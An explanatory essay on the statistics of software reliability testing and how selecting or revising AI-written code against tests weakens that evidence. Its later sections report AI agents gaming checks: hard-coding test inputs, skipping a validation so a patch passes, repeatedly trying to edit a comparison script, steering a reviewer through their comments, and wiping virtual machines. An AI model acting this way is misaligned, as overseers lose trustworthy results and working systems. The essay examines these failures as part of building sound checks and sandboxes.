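Fixing faults as they appear makes a program more reliable, but progress slows. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs remove faults that cause failures less and less often. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

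Using several versions and voting doesn't avoid the problem either. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. Suppose two instead fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely reveal no shared failure, and a tester who took this as evidence of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can disprove independence for moderately reliable programs, but they can't confirm it when failures are too rare to observe.

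These calculations assume that testing an hour of operation takes an hour. Many programs written by AI systems are small functions that a computer can run much faster than anyone will use them. If one run takes a microsecond, 3 billion tests take 50 minutes and bound the failure rate at one in a billion runs. Butler and Finelli allow for this case, calculating that a system needing one input a month could be tested to their target in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. For a flight control program that reads ten inputs a second, however, one failure in a billion runs would mean a failure about every three years of continuous operation.

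Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence. They deny ever proposing a fixed limit of the kind engineers often quote, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. Littlewood and Strigini add that faster computers have made very long test runs feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle now matter more. These doubts seem to be the main problem for differential testing.

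### When the check misses failures

Suppose the check misses a fraction c of the program's failures. The program fails at rate p, but the tester sees failures only at rate p(1 − c). A run of n tests without a visible failure limits that visible rate to about 3/n, so

p ≤ (3/n) / (1 − c)

| Share of failures missed (c) | Limit after a million tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 in a million |
| 0.5 | 6 in a million |
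| 0.9 | 30 in a million |
| 0.99 | 300 in a million |
| 1 | none |

The value of c depends on the program as well as the check. If a tester compares version C, which doesn't sort its list, with the correct version A, every failure of C is visible and c is 0. If the tester compares C with another copy of C, c is 1.

When c is 1, testing more inputs doesn't help. If two versions chosen at random from Ron and colleagues' 48 agree on every input, there is still about a 30% chance that both contain the shared fault, assuming the fault makes them return the same wrong values. If five versions agree on every input, the chance that all five contain it is about 10%.

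Measuring c directly would require a list of the program's failures, including those the check missed, and a tester who could produce that list wouldn't need the check. But several kinds of evidence give a rough idea of c.

Benchmarks with reference solutions are one way to estimate c. If two sampled programs differ on a share I of all inputs (the incoherence), comparing them exposes failures of the first program on between I/2 and I of all inputs. The share is I/2 if exactly one program is wrong whenever they differ, and I if both are. Valentin and colleagues measured average error of 30% and incoherence of 12% on the benchmark MBPP. The comparison therefore exposed between 6 and 12 of every 30 failures and missed 60% to 80% of them, which puts c between 0.6 and 0.8 and makes the limit 2.5 to 5 times weaker. These averages cover many tasks and models, so c could be much higher for a particular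 program.

The share of mutants' wrong outputs that the check catches gives another rough estimate. It probably understates c, because a small mechanical change rarely resembles a misreading of the request. On the real mistakes that Hamidi and colleagues studied, model-written tests failed to detect at least three quarters of the faults they triggered.

The most direct evidence comes from checking a random sample of the matching outputs by hand. If all m outputs in the sample are right, at most about 3/m of the matching outputs are wrong. Checking 300 gives a limit of 1%, and a million automatic comparisons can't lower that limit unless the tester knows something about c. To establish a limit of 3 in a million this way, the tester would have to check a million outputs by hand, which is the work differential testing is supposed to save.

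Dismissing differences can also raise c. If a tester attributes every difference between versions A and B on even-length lists to the two conventions for the middle value, the comparison can no longer reveal bugs that affect only those lists.

Adding a different kind of evidence to testing should increase confidence unless it relies on the same assumptions. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model a safety case that combines testing with a formal proof. In one plausible example, adding the proof cuts the remaining doubt to a third of what testing alone left. But they expect doubts about the specification and the oracle to be correlated, and they found that a favourable second argument can reduce overall confidence.

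### Usage, independence and changes

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the test inputs and the later real inputs must have identical distributions, not just similar ones. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. Records of past operation will usually leave out that combination, so a new user whose equipment occasionally produces it will see failures, however good the records look.

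A tester can still limit the failure rate when inputs in testing and in use have different distributions, if the tester knows how they differ. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in testing, and the limit becomes 3k/n. For example, if half the test lists have an even length but all the user's lists do, and the lists are otherwise alike, k is 2. In the maintenance-mode example there is no finite k, because the tests never include an input that occurs in use. If 2% of a user's lists contain negative numbers and the input generator never produces such lists, no number of tests can bring the limit below 2%.

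An informal request rarely specifies how often each kind of input will occur. If the program replaces an older one, the old program's logs may provide a realistic sample. Otherwise the tester has to guess, and it makes sense to report the guess along with the limit.

The test environment also has to match the one in which the program will be used. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS signals. Assessors switched on a GPS jammer anyway, and the program soon stopped working properly.

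Tests that resemble one another provide less evidence than their number suggests. A tester who draws 100 random lists and makes 10,000 small changes to each, without altering its length, has a million tests. But for a fault that depends only on length, these amount to just 100 independent tests, so the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3%.

Programs that remember earlier inputs cause a similar problem. Ladkin and Littlewood consider a client who wants to use an operating system for a critical task and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. The system's behaviour can depend on everything since start-up, so a single test is the whole period from start-up to shutdown, and the number of hours is the wrong number to put in the formula. Software that returns to the same initial state after each use, as many protection systems do, doesn't have this problem.

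Finally, the limit applies only to the exact program that the tester ran. If a model rewrites the program, even from the same prompt, the count restarts at zero. Compiling the same code differently can also restart it. In Bun, for example, a fault appeared only in the release build.

A repair also resets the count, because it may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain high confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without seeing it fail. If a function finishes in a millisecond, the tester can run it many times quickly. The tester should draw new random inputs, though, since a program repaired to pass the old ones may pass them without being generally reliable. Selecting or training programs on test results weakens the evidence in a similar way.

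### Estimating the chance of new behaviour

A tester may also want to know how much of a program's behaviour the tests have reached. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a method from ecologists, who use the species they have seen only once to estimate how much they have yet to discover. The tester sorts the inputs by the behaviour they cause, such as the path they take through the code. If f₁ behaviours have each occurred exactly once in n tests, the Good–Turing estimate is

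P(the next input shows new behaviour) ≈ f₁/n

In a simple case, the "behaviour" is the length of the input list. Ten random lists have lengths 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 7 and 8. Two lengths, 7 and 8, occur only once, so the estimated chance that the next list has a new length is 2/10, or 20%.

Any of the ten lists could have come last. If the tester sets one aside at random, there is a 2 in 10 chance that its length doesn't occur among the other nine. The eleventh list should have roughly the same chance of having a new length.

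Böhme tested the image library libjpeg-turbo with AFL, a widely used fuzzer. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which gives a 1 in 142,000 chance that the next input finds a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the chance had fallen to 1 in 1.3 million. Someone reading AFL's display would have inferred the opposite trend, because the last new path had appeared 18 minutes before the first check and 31 seconds before the second.

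No input had crashed the library. Böhme treats a crash as a separate behaviour, so the chance that the next input causes one can't be higher than the chance that it produces new behaviour. But this limit is much looser than the one from counting tests. By the 3/n rule, 63.6 million inputs without a crash mean that the crash rate is at most about 1 in 21 million, with 95% confidence and again assuming the tests are independent. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore more useful for deciding whether to continue testing than for estimating reliability.

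A program can behave the same way on two inputs but give the right answer for only one. For example, [1, 2, 3] and [3, 1, 2] take the same path through version C, which returns the right answer only for the first. If this never happened, a test run could support a stronger reliability claim, because a person could check one output for each behaviour, and any remaining failures would have to involve behaviours that the tests hadn't reached.

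The estimate also assumes that every input comes from the same distribution, which isn't true of a guided fuzzer like AFL. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer creates many variations of it, and some of these take the same path. A path that ordinary random testing would have reached only once soon occurs several times and no longer counts towards f₁, so the estimate can be too low. A discovery can also open up a large area of code at once. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo test, a related forecasting method predicted that the fuzzer would have covered 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but it actually covered 83.3%.

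Böhme still reports reasonably low bias for six programs over 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. But in *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) calls for new ways to correct the bias. He also warns that the estimates cover only failures that the check recognises, on inputs that the fuzzer can generate. A tester who needs a trustworthy figure could turn off the fuzzer's guidance at the end of the run and draw a fresh set of inputs from a fixed distribution.

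### Problems where random tests cover every input

For a few mathematical problems, random tests can support a conclusion about every input, so the usage distribution doesn't matter. These problems have a structure that makes any mistake show up in a large share of the tests.

A method that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s checks whether a matrix C is the product of two others, A and B:

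1. Choose a vector r whose entries are each 0 or 1 at random.
2. Multiply B by r, then A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two results differ, C is wrong.

The two results always match if C is the right product, and match at most half the time if it is wrong. To see why, let D be the difference between the true product and C, so that the two results differ by D times r. If C is wrong, D has an entry that isn't zero, and a random 0 or 1 in r decides whether that entry is added to its row's total. Whatever the rest of the row adds up to, at least one of the two choices makes the total nonzero, which exposes the mistake.

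After 20 rounds, a wrong product has less than one chance in a million of passing (1 in 2²⁰). This holds for every pair of matrices and every mistake, as long as nobody knows r when producing C. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to recalculate the product the ordinary way.

Polynomial identity testing extends the idea to formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If two such formulas of degree at most d aren't equivalent, they give the same value with probability at most d/s when each variable takes a random value from a set of s numbers. For example, (x + y)² and x² + y² differ by 2xy, so they agree only if x or y is zero. When x and y are random integers from 0 to 999, that happens about 0.2% of the time. A few matching random tests are therefore very strong evidence that two low-degree formulas agree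 on every input.

Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to test some programs without comparing them to another program. Suppose a program P should multiply a number by 7 and give the remainder after dividing by 1,000. The tester draws random x and y and checks that P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y), ignoring multiples of 1,000. If this check fails with a small probability δ, some function that always satisfies the relation must agree with P on all but at most a fraction 2δ of inputs. A program that multiplied by 8 would also pass, so the tester must also check that P(x + 1) is 7 more than P(x), again ignoring multiples of 1,000.

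The relation works so well because only multiplication by a constant satisfies it everywhere. Most metamorphic relations are much weaker.

The same relation can correct the program's remaining mistakes. To calculate P(x) for a particular x, the user draws a random r and computes P(x + r) − P(r). The inputs x + r and r are individually random even though x isn't, so if P is wrong on 1% of inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time for any x. If the user does this five times and takes the most common result, it is wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

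Mirage, which Mengdi Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to tensor programs, the calculations on large arrays of numbers inside neural networks. It searches for faster versions of a program and compares each one with the original on random numbers, using exact modular arithmetic. It handles only programs built from certain operations, such as matrix multiplication, division and a limited use of exponentials. For these programs, Wu and colleagues proved that repeating the random tests can make the risk of accepting a non-equivalent version as small as the tester likes. The proof concerns exact arithmetic, so rounding errors on a real chip need a separate check.

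Most programs don't have this structure because they can be wrong on a single input and right on all the others. Two different quadratic formulas in one variable can agree on at most two values. But if you take a program that computes x² and add a line that returns 0 when x is 123,456, it will still agree with the original on every other number, and a random test will almost never reveal the change. The two programs that Mokav separated with a string of exactly 50 characters differed in much the same way. Böhme takes a comparison from the computer scientist John Rushby: engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes gradually, while software can change its behaviour completely from one input to the next.

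Testing alone can't establish that a program has the right structure, since even a million matching outputs don't rule out an extra line that adds a special case. That information has to come from the code. In Mirage, the structure is known because programs are built from a fixed list of operations, whereas an AI system writing ordinary Python can add a special case anywhere.

Some everyday tasks, such as sorting a list or finding the middle value of a list of odd length, allow a complete check of each output, much as Freivalds's method does for matrices. If the check takes little compute, it makes sense to keep running it after the program goes into use. It then covers the inputs users supply, so nobody has to predict them.

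## When AI systems are selected or trained on the test results

Test results put an upper bound on a program's failure rate only if they did not influence which program the tester ends up with. With AI-written code they usually do influence it, because a system writes many candidates and keeps one that passes, or a coding agent revises its program until every test passes. In both cases, the final program would pass those tests whether or not it was correct.

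### Screening a hundred wrong programs

Suppose an AI system writes 100 programs for the same request, and each is wrong on a different 0.1% of inputs. A tester runs every program on 1,000 random inputs and recognises every failure. A program passes with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so about 37 of the 100 pass. These 37 are exactly as unreliable as the 63 that failed, but none of the 1,000 inputs triggered their faults.

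Rerunning the same tests finds no new faults, because a program that passed them once will pass them again. New random inputs may expose faults that the earlier tests missed.

| Rounds of 1,000 tests | Wrong programs left, same tests | Wrong programs left, fresh tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 37 |
| 2 | 37 | 14 |
| 3 | 37 | 5 |
| 4 | 37 | 2 |

If the tester follows the first round with 10,000 fresh inputs instead, the chance that even one of the 37 gets through is about 1 in 600.

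Choosing among candidates also makes the 3/n limit on the failure rate less reliable after n tests without a failure. After 1,000 tests, that limit is 0.3%. A program that fails on 0.5% of inputs has less than a 1% chance of passing all 1,000. But if a system writes 100 such programs, each with a different fault, there is about a 49% chance that at least one passes, and the tester would then report a false limit.

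The tester can correct for this if all k candidates existed before anyone drew the inputs. The chance that any candidate with a failure rate above p passes all n tests is at most k(1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a new limit:

p ≈ ln(20k)/n

For one candidate, the limit is the familiar 3/n. For 100 candidates it is 7.6/n, and for a million it is 16.8/n. Picking a winner from 100 programs therefore makes the limit only about two and a half times as large. But a user who doesn't know how many programs were compared can't make this correction.

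### An agent that revises until the tests pass

How much an agent's revisions weaken the evidence depends on what it learns from each failed attempt. If it learns only that something failed, the formula above still applies, with k as the number of attempts, because every attempt before the last got the same reply and the agent learned nothing about particular inputs.

Agents usually see much more, including the failing input and the expected output. If an agent learns that version C of the middle-value program returned 1 instead of 2 for [3, 1, 2], it may add the missing sort, or it may add a line that returns 2 for that one list. Either change passes the test. In the extreme case, the program is a table of the 1,000 test inputs and their expected outputs, which passes every test and fails on nearly every other input. Once the agent has seen the tests, the number of tests passed no longer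 gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

Using fresh inputs for every attempt makes it useless to special-case earlier inputs, but a faulty program can still pass by luck. A program that fails on 0.1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing a fresh set of 1,000, so an agent that may submit it three times gets it through about 75% of the time. The tester therefore still has to count the attempts.

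Selection also changes which faults are left. Suppose that 90 of 100 wrong programs fail visibly on 1% of inputs, and the other 10 have a fault that the check can't detect, perhaps because the reference program has it too. At first, the check can catch 90% of the wrong programs. If the tester discards programs that fail, 1,000 tests will almost certainly remove all 90, and the check can't catch any of the 10 that remain, however many new inputs the tester tries. An estimate of the share of wrong programs that the check misses will therefore be too low for the remaining programs if it was made before selection.

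If developers train a model by rewarding it whenever its program passes the tests, the model produces more of whatever passes, including programs with mistakes that the tests don't detect. A tester who later runs the same kind of tests on the model's programs will see fewer failures, partly because the programs are better and partly because the remaining mistakes are the ones such tests miss.

### Accepted patches that behave differently

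SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problem reports, provides evidence on how often a program passes its tests and is still wrong. An AI system gets a report and the project's code and writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. The benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers edited when they fixed the problem.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's tests on the 877 accepted patches from three AI tools. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' own fix passed.

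They then compared each accepted patch with the developers' fix, using a differential testing tool they call PatchDiff:

1. PatchDiff traces which functions lead from the existing tests to the changed code, and selects up to ten of them to test.
2. A language model, GPT-4o mini, receives both patches and the surrounding code, and writes tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other.
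3. If a test fails with both patches, the model gets two chances to repair it.
4. PatchDiff runs each successful test 20 times with each patch and discards it unless one of the patches passes every time.

PatchDiff exposed a difference for 260 patches (29.6%), most of which had passed all the developers' tests. Ma and colleagues later searched fixes by the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 for differences and found them in a similar share, nearly a third.

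A difference doesn't prove that the patch is wrong, so the team inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 patches wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51. One of the undecided patches concerned an error when saving figures in the plotting library Matplotlib. After a user reloads a saved figure, the AI-written patch leaves it without its canvas, while the developers' version keeps the canvas accessible. It isn't clear from the report which behavior the user needs.

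One of the clearly wrong patches concerned the mathematics library SymPy. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers fixed the faulty check, but the AI tool CodeStory made SymPy skip it whenever evaluation was off. CodeStory's patch removed the error and passed the benchmark, but it also let SymPy accept points whose coordinates are imaginary. PatchDiff exposed this with a test that tries to create such a point.

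Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the accepted patches were wrong, which would inflate the tools' success rates by an average of 6.4 percentage points. (The abstract gives 6.2, but 6.4 fits the other figures better.) This estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong. If all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31%. Both shares leave out any mistakes that PatchDiff and the developers' tests missed.

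The three tools had no access to the tests used to evaluate them. Older program-repair tools did, and they revised a program until it passed. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2015 study by Martinez and others inspected 84 such patches and found only 11 correct. Another study from that year, by Qi and others, found that most such patches amounted to deleting the feature that caused the failure. These tools worked from the tests, not from a written report, so they are only loosely comparable to today's agents. But one would expect such deletions from a search that stops as soon as the tests pass.

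### Tests that reject correct solutions

The same benchmark also has tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had this flaw. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests accepted only code written in a particular way. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not mention. The rest of the flawed problems had other faults.

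The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing. Still, it comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, even if every other problem is sound.

One task asked for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The developers' fix added a function called "get_annotation", which the tests import by name. The task description doesn't mention this function, so a correct solution that gives it a different name fails.

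False alarms like this make AI systems look worse, while the errors that PatchDiff found make them look better. The two don't necessarily cancel out, because a test with an unstated requirement favours systems that have memorised the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

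OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark's tasks, adapting its approach over 15 turns. All three reproduced the developers' fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. The developers' tests are hidden from a model while it works, but hiding them doesn't help much if the model was trained on the solution.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, in which an automated filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents reviewed those 286, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Engineers also reviewed the 286, five per task, and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about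 30% of the tasks are broken, but the true figure could be higher because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

Some of these faults make tests too lenient, so they let incomplete fixes pass rather than reject correct work. For 9.4% of the benchmark, lenient tests were the engineers' most common choice of main problem, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

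The best scores seem too high to be explained by skill alone. The top pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the only broken tasks a model could pass were those with lenient tests, the highest possible score would be 75% to 77%, depending on whose count one uses. A model that scored higher must have guessed an unstated requirement or known the answer, unless the reviewers labeled some sound tasks as broken.

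Training a model on tasks like these would reward it for guessing other people's function names. Wrong tests can also lead to repairs that break correct programs, as happened with AgentCoder.

### Rebuilding a game from its compiled code

A project from October 2026 shows how much the result depends on the check when agents revise their work thousands of times. Over three months, the developer Maurice Heumann used AI agents to rebuild the source code of the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from its compiled program. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* recounts his report.

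Heumann began with three agents that wrote code and one that reviewed it. After a month, they had rebuilt about 80% of the functions, and the game could start, show its menu and load maps, according to IT之家's *3 个月、超 5000 亿词元*. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. Functions had the wrong inputs or data types, and the agents had invented some logic and left some out.

Heumann gives two reasons why the reviewing agent had let all of this through. The reviewer had no objective standard for accepting code, and the writing agents had added comments that justified their changes. These comments "effectively acted as unintentional prompt injection", meaning that text the reviewer was supposed to assess steered its judgment. Removing all comments from the code helped a lot, but trying to rescue the first month's work took longer than starting again would have.

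The team then replaced the reviewer with a script. They compiled each rebuilt function with the same compiler that had produced the original game, and the script compared the result with the original function byte by byte. Addresses differ between the two programs, so the script compared what they pointed to instead. Each function either passed or failed, and an automated system rechecked earlier passes whenever the code changed.

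The agents immediately tried to cheat. Some wrote inline assembly, which puts machine instructions directly into the source code. Others repeatedly tried to edit the script so it would skip their function.

Unlike editing the script, which breaks the check, using inline assembly exposes a gap in what the check covers. A function made of copied machine instructions does behave like the original, so the script correctly reported a match. But the team wanted C++ code that people could read and change, and matching bytes don't establish that. They had to add this requirement as a list of banned shortcuts.

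By the end, the rebuilt code contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched the original exactly. Heumann believes the other 16% also behave correctly, and reports that the game "runs flawlessly". The evidence for those functions is much weaker, since the faulty first version could also load maps. IT之家 attributes the mismatches to the linker, which joins the compiled parts, and to features that vary between builds.

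Selection does little harm to a check that requires identical machine code and data. Random tests only sample a program's behaviour, so an agent that tries often enough may pass by luck. Two functions with the same machine instructions and data behave alike on every input, so a match after a thousand attempts is worth as much as a match on the first. Tom's Hardware's *Why native PC ports of console games are suddenly everywhere* describes developers who rely on this by letting agents retry until the bytes match. With the exact check, even cheap models that had previously "produced extremely bad results" became useful to Heumann.

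Few tasks allow such a check, though. It needs the original program and compiler, and it would reject even a faithful port to another language or a faithful but faster version.

### Keeping a check useful

For most programs, the tester has to rely on a check that can become weaker when programs are selected for passing it. If the program is small and runs quickly, the simplest remedy is to generate new random inputs after the agent has finished. The tester should use these inputs only once and generate another set after any repair. New inputs can expose a program that passed by luck or by treating the earlier test inputs as special cases. They can't expose a mistake that the compared programs share, or one that appears only on inputs the generator never produces.

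Larger projects often depend on handwritten tests. Writing a new set takes a lot of work, so testers hold some tests back instead, as MirrorCode does. Wang and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how much this can help. They estimate that about 97 of the 877 accepted patches were wrong, and existing tests that the benchmark never ran caught 68 of those, or about 70%. The real share is probably lower, because the 97 include none of the undecided patches.

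Hidden tests become less useful as information about them leaks. Each reported score reveals a little, and public code reveals much more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. OpenAI now favours privately written tasks, which are harder to leak but take experts a long time to write.

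A second oracle helps only if it detects faults that the first misses. After selection, its value depends on how well it does on the programs that passed the first. A check that catches 90% of all wrong programs may catch few of the remaining ones if it works much like the first. Heumann's reviewing agent nominally gave a second opinion, but it wasn't independent of the writers because it read their explanations.

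PatchDiff did better as a second check because it searched directly for differences in behaviour between two patches. On the 133 accepted patches that all the tools could handle, it found a difference for 56, while two general test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found none. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Pynguin produced tests for only 3 patches and CoverUp for 40, mostly because of technical problems. Unlike fresh inputs, PatchDiff needs the developers' fix as a reference. It also needs people to judge the differences, which they could do in only a third of the cases they inspected.

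Intezer used a second check on its rebuilt malware. According to Help Net Security, its system translated each function's machine code into a more readable form and compared the rebuilt function with the original. Intezer doesn't seem to have published how many mistakes this comparison caught, so its benefit is hard to judge. If developers let agents revise their work until both checks pass, the second check also becomes part of the selection, and the tester needs a third to judge the final result.

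None of this helps if the agent can change the check. Heumann's automated system computes a short string, called a hash, that changes if anyone edits the comparison script. It compares this hash with a value stored where the code under test can't alter it. This protects the script, but a similar project would also need to protect the compiler, the original program and the list of functions to compare, because changing any of these could turn a failure into a pass. The simplest protection is probably to run the final check on a separate machine that the agents can't write to. Heumann's agents wiped some of the virtual machines they were working on, and he has since begun to build a sandbox to contain the agents.
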